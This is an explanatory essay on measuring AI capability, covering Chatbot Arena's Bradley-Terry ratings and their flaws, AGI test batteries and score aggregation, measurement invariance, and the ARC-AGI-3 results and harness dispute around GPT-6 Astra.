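An imitation test gives a model no credit for being better than people, so it cannot rank two models that both are. Preference leaderboards instead rank models by which of two answers people prefer, and the models don't have to pass as human. On Chatbot Arena, the most influential of these leaderboards, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one.

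The leaderboard turns these votes into one rating per model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives the rule: the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals the difference between their scores. On the scale that chess players use for their Elo ratings, it reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and the probability is 1/1.56, which is 64%. A lead of 10 points corresponds to 51.4% of votes, and it would take nearly 5,000 direct votes to distinguish that from a tie.

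The ratings are the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, describes this calculation as a logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 for the model whose answer appeared first, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the votes shows how uncertain each rating is.

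Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. No rating therefore corresponds to human level, and a leaderboard cannot support a claim that AGI has arrived. It could place people on the scale only if they wrote some of the anonymous answers.

### When one number per model is not enough

The Bradley-Terry model always produces a ranking, even when the votes do not contain one. Suppose three models meet in 100 votes per pair. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Each model has 100 wins and 100 losses, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50–50 split for every pair, but every pair split 70–30. Three identical models would also get equal ratings, so somebody who saw only the leaderboard could not tell the two situations apart.

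The result also depends on how often each pair meets, even when the models and voters' tastes stay the same. If A and B meet 1,000 times instead of 100 and nothing else changes, A ends up about 124 points above B, with C halfway between them. A then ranks above C even though C beats A 70% of the time, and C ranks above B even though B beats C just as often.

Real votes are less extreme. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model in direct comparison, but the votes did not fit a complete ranking of all the models. This matters less to somebody who wants to know which model is best than to somebody who cares whether a model is sixth or ninth.

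Similar models cause a different problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1. Suppose people are evenly split between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome. Almost all of them would prefer Paris with a free coffee to Paris without one, but the coffee would barely change the split between Paris and Rome. If each option has a single score, no set of scores can produce both results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* traces failures of this kind in Chatbot Arena to similar models, which people tell apart more decisively than the scores predict. A new version of a model can therefore be a clear improvement on the old one and still gain only a few points.

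### Private tests and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one's score. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data from the site, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit labs combined. The Arena also showed some companies' models to voters more often and removed fewer of them.

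Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when all the variants are equally good. If a company tests 20 identical variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove that advantage, but not the benefit of choosing the variant that voters like best, which may not be the best at anything else.

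The researchers trained models on different proportions of Arena data with a fixed training budget. A moderate amount improved results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, by an estimated 112% in relative terms, but did little for other tasks. This is strong evidence that a developer can raise a model's position in such a ranking without making it much more capable in general. It does not show how much of any particular company's rating came from doing so.

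The leaderboard's operators replied that they invite every developer to submit more models, and that it is not unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more. That may answer competitors' complaints about fairness, but it doesn't help readers who take the published rating as a measure of general quality.

### What voters reward

A developer can win votes with longer answers and tidier formatting. The usual correction adds the difference in length to the regression that produces the ratings, so that they estimate how people would vote if both answers were equally long. In August 2024, the Arena's operators introduced a correction for length, headings, lists and bold text, of which length had the largest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up the ranking and GPT-4o mini moved down. However, answers are sometimes longer because they contain more useful content, and the correction removes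 some of the credit for that too.

Replacing the voters with a language model does not solve the problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds circular preferences in these judges too, and also corrects for their bias toward long answers. It then checks its ranking against Chatbot Arena, so human votes remain the standard.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This is slightly overstated, because a voter who asks for a recipe or a letter of complaint can usually tell which answer is more useful. The conclusion is more plausible when the question is hard and both models can answer it better than the voter could.

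Suppose that on such questions the stronger model is right 95% of the time and the weaker one 80%, that their errors are independent, and that voters prefer the weaker model's style 60% of the time. If voters cannot spot any errors, the stronger model gets 40% of the votes and is rated 70 points below the weaker one. Even if they spot every error, it gets slightly less than half the votes, because only one of the two answers is right in 23% of cases and voters choose by style in the other 77%. As both models improve, cases where only one answer is right become rarer, so style decides a larger share of the votes.

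Voters could avoid this by asking questions that only the stronger model can answer, but they would need to know which questions those are and be able to check the answers. Checking is sometimes easy, even for people who couldn't do the task themselves. Somebody who cannot write a program can run two and see which works, and somebody who plays chess badly can rank two chess engines by having them play each other. But a mistake in a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis may go unnoticed for years. Professionals who grade blind can check more kinds of answers, but they face the same problem once the models know more than they do.

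## Cognitive test batteries made for people

Voters on a leaderboard can't reliably grade answers to questions that are too hard for them. Psychologists avoid this problem by writing questions with known answers, and they have been turning the results into measures of human ability for more than a century. Several researchers want to use similar tests to check whether a machine has reached AGI.

### Ten domains with equal weights

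The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at imagining how paper folds, so psychologists attribute both to one visual ability. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities above them, and a general factor at the top. It includes the general factor because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Almost all major IQ tests are now based on this theory.

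Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory and gave each 10 points out of 100. They count a system with all 100 points as AGI. Each domain's points are divided among its narrow abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding the rule behind a set of examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one adaptation test, the player must sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

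| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
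| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user explained yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't become obsolete when any one dataset does. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest rephrasing questions to catch models trained on the originals. But they accept that two graders can give the same system different totals, which makes it hard to rank models only a few points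 apart.

Long-term memory storage is the largest gap, because neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next. Developers work around this by putting earlier material back into the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks with weeks of accumulated material. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, so they would have no reason to object to a workaround that succeeded. Letting a system work in its harness for a month and then asking it about the first week could settle much of this.

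In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their published results cannot confirm or refute Brockman's belief about Astra. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) presented the framework as a sign that AI was already halfway to AGI. "Halfway" is a loose reading of 57 points, since the remaining 43 may be harder to gain. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

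### Levels and profiles

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that combine two scales, one for performance and one for the range of tasks a system can do. On the performance scale, the 50th percentile is "competent" and the 90th is "expert". According to Todd, even the paper's 2025 update rated existing systems only "emerging".

This framework requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including some in which a system must judge its own thinking, but it doesn't list them. Todd thought that the systems of early 2026 were experts at coding tasks that take several hours but worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days. Someone has to decide how much such a weakness counts before assigning these systems a level.

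Burnell and colleagues set out to fill this gap in 2026 with their ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike Burnell and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition, and they give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Both teams started from research on human cognition, so that research is evidently compatible with more than one list.

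Under the protocol, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Every faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The tasks should also range from easy to very hard for people, since some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI.

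So far this is a plan, and the paper's three profiles are all of invented systems. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so models may have seen them in training. Burnell and colleagues are developing private tests with academic researchers.

One drawback of percentiles is that they depend on how widely people's scores vary. Suppose people average 50 points on two tests, with a standard deviation of 2 points on one and 15 on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a system that scores 54 on both is at about the 98th percentile on the first test and the 61st on the second. Percentiles also can't distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone in the sample. A percentile profile is therefore better for judging whether a system has reached a threshold than for ranking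 very strong models.

### Which people set the standard

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, which affects how the 57% should be interpreted. For Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, so a lawyer who has forgotten calculus and cannot keep a beat would lose points. If most graduates scored around 80%, a system that scored 85% would outscore them and still fall short of AGI. The score required for AGI is therefore higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, but how much higher is unknown without scores from real adults.

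Todd objects to comparisons with randomly selected people because employers hire specialists. That is a good reason to compare a machine with skilled adults when asking whether it could take over people's jobs. But if "skilled" means skilled at the task being tested, no person comes close to the 50th percentile of skilled adults across law, surgery, translation and programming. A representative sample of people is a better comparison when asking whether a machine has the range of abilities of one human mind.

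### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how their ten scores are combined. Suppose one system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, and another scores 80% in all ten. The arithmetic mean is 90% for the first and 80% for the second. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% for the first and 80% for the second. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score, is affected even more by low scores.

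| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Score in the weak domain at which the two would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 80% | None: the uneven system leads even with 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 80% | 11% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 80% | 29% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of one formula,

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

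where s₁ to s_n are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the lowest score as p falls without limit. The uneven system ranks higher as long as p is above about 0.47.

The work that people want done can narrow the choice of p. Suppose a score of 80% means success on 80% of attempts, and failures are independent. If each job needs only one of the ten abilities, chosen at random, the uneven system completes 90% of jobs and the even one 80%, which match their arithmetic means. If every job needs all ten, the uneven system completes none and the even one about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as their success on jobs of this second kind. Most real jobs fall between these two cases.

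Fourati argues for the stricter rules because human abilities depend on one another and a machine's weakest part often limits the whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system scoring 90% overall and 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets the same result as a system with nine scores of 10% and one zero. A deaf scholar could score close to zero on auditory processing, but hardly anyone would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A strict rule is most plausible for an ability that no other ability can replace, and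 people will disagree about which abilities those are.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the domains, because finer divisions make zeros more likely. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning if the scores for its five parts are added up. Fourati takes their geometric mean instead and gets 19% if the parts keep their weights and 5% if they count equally, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

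As a compromise, Fourati averages the formula over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. These figures partly depend on how he handles scores of zero. GPT-5's memory score of zero should make its geometric mean zero, but he reports 16% because he replaces every zero with, in effect, a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth would give a geometric mean of 31%, and a billionth would give 8%. He also points out that 24% is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common scale.

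GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in the other three, so no rule here ranks GPT-4 higher. The strictest rules can give both models a zero.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's score on a human test may not measure the trait the test was made for. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where it might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. A short test can indicate a broad ability because researchers have checked, in many people, that those who do well on it also do well on related tasks. If a model arrives at its answers differently from people, its score may predict much less about what else it can do.

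The technical requirement is measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. A maths problem written in difficult English violates this because it also tests English. People who are still learning the language score lower than native speakers who are just as good at maths.

Sühr and colleagues describe the score on one question with a simple equation:

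score = α + λ × ability + random error.

Here α is the expected score with zero ability, and λ, the loading, is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose α is 20 and λ is 0.8 for people, so that someone with an ability of 50 can expect a score of 60. A model that has seen many similar questions in training might have an α of 40, so the same ability would give it an expected score of 80. Anyone who uses the human equation to interpret that 80 will conclude that the model's ability is 75.

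To test for invariance, researchers would give the same questions to many people and many models and estimate α and λ separately for each group. They would then check, in order, whether the same questions cluster together in both groups, whether the loadings match, and whether the starting points match. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that researchers cannot interpret a gap in scores between groups as a gap in ability until a test has passed the last of these checks.

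It is hard to find many suitable models. One leaderboard listed about 4,500, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of them derive from very few original models. Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a whole population, because its answers change with the prompt.

Some of the clearest failures of invariance come from questionnaires about personality and values. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires ask about a trait in opposite directions, such as whether someone is talkative and whether they are quiet. People who agree with one statement usually disagree with the other, and the correlations between their two sets of answers were between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with one statement tended to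 agree with both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar bias on a standard personality test, and the models' answers did not group into the five traits found in people.

This is only indirect evidence about ability tests, because their answers are right or wrong and a habit of agreeing is little help. But ability tests have their own distortions. Sühr and colleagues cite findings that models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text, and that reordering the answer options can change their scores.

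A battery can still be useful if it fails a strict test of invariance. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding even for comparisons between human populations, and human questionnaires often fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues could also reply that they are checking whether a machine can do certain tasks, which doesn't require a hidden trait behind the answers. That reply works for the tasks they tested, but a claim of general intelligence also covers untested tasks, so it needs some evidence that success carries over to them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that research has yet to establish how their faculties relate to real-world performance.

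The objection is less damaging to rankings of models. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, and they cite experiments in which models kept their order on a new version of a test even though their scores changed. But they add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, whereas rival companies train their models on different data. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this critique and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

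### Using a battery to find gaps

The best defence of these batteries is that they locate gaps even if the total score is arbitrary. For example, GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage doesn't depend on how much weight that domain gets. Another advantage, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the ten domains come from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a system fail it. The weights and the adaptations of the tests for machines were chosen later, so they lack this protection.

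A gap in one domain can have a narrower cause than the domain's name suggests. GPT-4 scored zero on a test of recognising letters and words, which included tasks such as finding the missing letter in "do_r". According to Burnell and colleagues, the way language models break up text makes spelling hard for them, so this failure shows little about how well GPT-4 understood what it read.

In judging whether a system has reached AGI, failures are stronger evidence than successes. A system that consistently fails at something nearly every educated adult can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, does not match people across all cognitive tasks, however high its total score. A perfect score would not show how well a system does on tasks outside the battery. The 2025 results are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5 was not AGI under this definition than a score of 100% would be that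 a later system is.

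## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI experiments

One way to find out how a system handles tasks outside a battery of tests is to make it learn something new during the test. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) argues that benchmarks measure skill, and so defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

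A test based on this definition has to control for prior knowledge, because somebody who plays chess will pick up a chess variant sooner even if they don't learn faster in general. Chollet therefore designed his puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose other shapes, and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each puzzle is new, so nobody can have practised it.

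### From grid puzzles to games

In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which often involve several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The best contest score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, and from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026 on ARC-AGI-2.

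ARC Prize replaced the grid puzzles with games because it believed that models had effectively practised for the puzzles. The private test puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could train a model on millions of imitations, which the model itself could invent, solve and check. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in the public puzzles. The test shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score.

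ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player has to explore, work out what the keys do and how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

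ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The commercial models are tested through their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the semi-private games will leak. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently by design, so training on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

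### How the score works

ARC Prize counts the actions a system needs to complete each level and compares them with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero, and ARC Prize ends the run once the system has used five times the human number. A level score cannot exceed 115%, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

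Within a game, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and never finishes the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 15/21 here, or 71%. The final score is the average over all games.

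Only actions in the game affect the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can therefore reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs within a game, but it doesn't measure computing time or what the player learned beforehand. A model trained on text about thousands of video games may guess immediately that a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left. People who play video games have the same advantage, but to a much smaller degree.

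When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that their successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%.

### The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra. It reports the model's results on the semi-private games under two harnesses. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls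 how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

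Under the standard harness, raising Astra's effort setting from medium to maximum added 24 points to its score and almost halved the cost. Astra generated more reasoning before each move but needed fewer moves, so ARC Prize paid for fewer requests.

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site The Next Web, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 percentage points above its best result under the standard harness. This is a little odd, because a model on that setting should have very little private reasoning to preserve. The condensed record of earlier play may help as much as the preserved reasoning does.

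In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). A level can score up to 115%, so very efficient levels can make up for less efficient ones in the same game. This is how Astra came so close to 100% even though it used at least as many actions as the median person on some levels. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

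### The argument for a common harness

After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison itself, points out that Astra had the adapter and Sol had the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead of Sol, but by 55 points rather than 92.

ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to come only from a minimal setup with the same prompt for every model and no added tools. One reason is that a harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. More serious harnesses also contain strategies that their designers worked out. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Its designers had developed it on three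 public games, and their strategies evidently suited only some of the others.

Others have since reported very high scores with custom harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. The paper reports 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, which are for the easier public games. The researchers also reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, but even a generous correction for these reruns would leave a large gain from the harness alone.

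If each company could use its own harness, a difference between two scores might reflect the engineers' work on the harnesses. This is a strong reason to use a common harness to rank models, but it leaves open how much memory that harness should allow.

### The argument that the common harness removes a memory

OpenAI argued the opposite in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before it launched Astra. Its researchers had wondered why Sol, which had helped solve open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped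 the oldest messages. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 frames.

The researchers turned on two settings that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, normally use. One preserves the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. These settings contain no advice about games, so the argument against custom harnesses mostly doesn't apply to them. A person who forgot her reasons for each move as soon as she made it would also do badly, and few people would take her score as a measure of how well she learns.

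News reports disagree about how exclusive this kind of harness is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both could be right, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival company cannot attach them to its own model. It can offer equivalents, and ARC Prize has since tested a Google model with an adapter too. In December 2026, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported scores for three later models:

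| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores are almost useless for ranking these models, because they all fall within a 2.5-point range at the top of the scale. The standard harness still separates the models clearly, but it may partly rank them by how well they write notes for themselves. That is a useful skill, but it is not the same as learning quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 could be ahead for either reason, and letting each model continue a game from another model's notes would help to show which.

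The standard harness therefore gives better evidence for ranking models, as long as readers don't infer more from the order than it supports. The adapter is fairer for judging whether a system has reached human level, because people remember their own reasoning during the test and customers would normally use the model with its memory switched on. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores side by side, according to TNW.

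### Effort and money

Even under the same harness, a comparison can mislead if the models run at different levels of effort. Under the standard harness, Gemini 4 Argon's 49.8% is higher than Astra's score at medium effort but lower than its score at high effort, so which model comes out ahead depends on the setting the tester chose for Astra. Comparing each model at its best setting avoids that problem, but the models may then cost very different amounts to run.

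ARC Prize plots every score on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* against cost because it regards solving problems with few resources as part of intelligence. A $20,000 limit would have changed Astra's result, because all four adapter runs in the table would have finished and none of the standard runs would have. A tester who wants to give every model the same budget might therefore prefer the adapter, while one who wants to test every company's model with the same software would choose the standard harness.

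Astra learned the games with fewer actions than most people needed, but it cost much more. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $20 per game.

### Whether people score 100% or 48%

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true because the first figure is a group's combined result and the second is the average for one person.

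ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that "100% solvable" means at least two people completed every level of each game. About ten members of the public usually tried each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people completed, keeping 135 after testing 414 candidates. The 100% is therefore a condition for including a game, and because different people may have solved different games, it doesn't mean that any one person could complete them all.

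ARC Prize published the number of attempts and successes for each of the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all the games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, and in 15 games fewer than half of the players finished. These results are compatible with the claim that people can solve every game, because if each of ten people has an independent 42% chance of solving a game, there is about a 96% chance that at least two of them will.

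OpenAI's 48% is an estimate of the average tester's efficiency score, based on the records of these attempts. Suppose three people complete a level in 50, 100 and 200 actions and a fourth gives up. The baseline is the median among those who finished, 100 actions, so the four score 115%, 100%, 25% and 0%. Their average is only 60%, even though most of them completed the level. The average counts people who failed as zero, while the baseline leaves them out.

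OpenAI benefits if the human figure is low, while ARC Prize benefits if it is high. Anyone can check OpenAI's estimate, because ARC Prize published the records of all 342 attempts. The average probably understates what people could do if they tried harder. Testers let people play for 20 minutes before asking them to finish, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some people gave up early and moved on to another game, perhaps because they earned $5 for each game they solved.

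People and models also received the games in different formats. People saw coloured pictures and models received grids of numbers as text, though ARC Prize says that both contained the same information. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. ARC Prize disagrees and cites the game on which Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the Duke harness, even though the format of the frames hadn't changed. But that harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have helped it interpret the frames. If so, some of the early gap between people and models came from the models' difficulty in interpreting the frames rather than in learning the game.

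Whether Astra reached human level with the standard harness depends on which of the two human figures is the threshold. It beat the average tester by 62.7% to 48%. The 48% comes from the public games and Astra played harder ones, so its lead would probably be larger if both had played the same games. If the threshold is 100%, which means matching the median successful player on the games as a whole, Astra fell far short with the standard harness and reached it only with the adapter.

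The second threshold is closer to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition compares a machine with the people who are good at each skill, and most people would fail such a test. If AGI instead means the abilities of one ordinary person, the threshold should be the average human score, preferably from people who had a reason to keep trying.

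### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, described Astra there as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But according to Live Science, he also wrote that ARC Prize was not claiming Astra was AGI.

His main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player thinks, and someone has already solved every level. Someone running a business has none of these advantages. The games also cover only a small part of what people can learn, so success at them is no evidence that a system could learn to negotiate a contract or comfort a patient as quickly as a person could.

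A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not by itself show that a system is general, because a specialised system can also score well. A team from Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal, using a system designed for these games that runs without an internet connection. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness, although the two systems played different sets of private games. Commercial models could also have trained on many imitation games, and the score alone would not reveal it.

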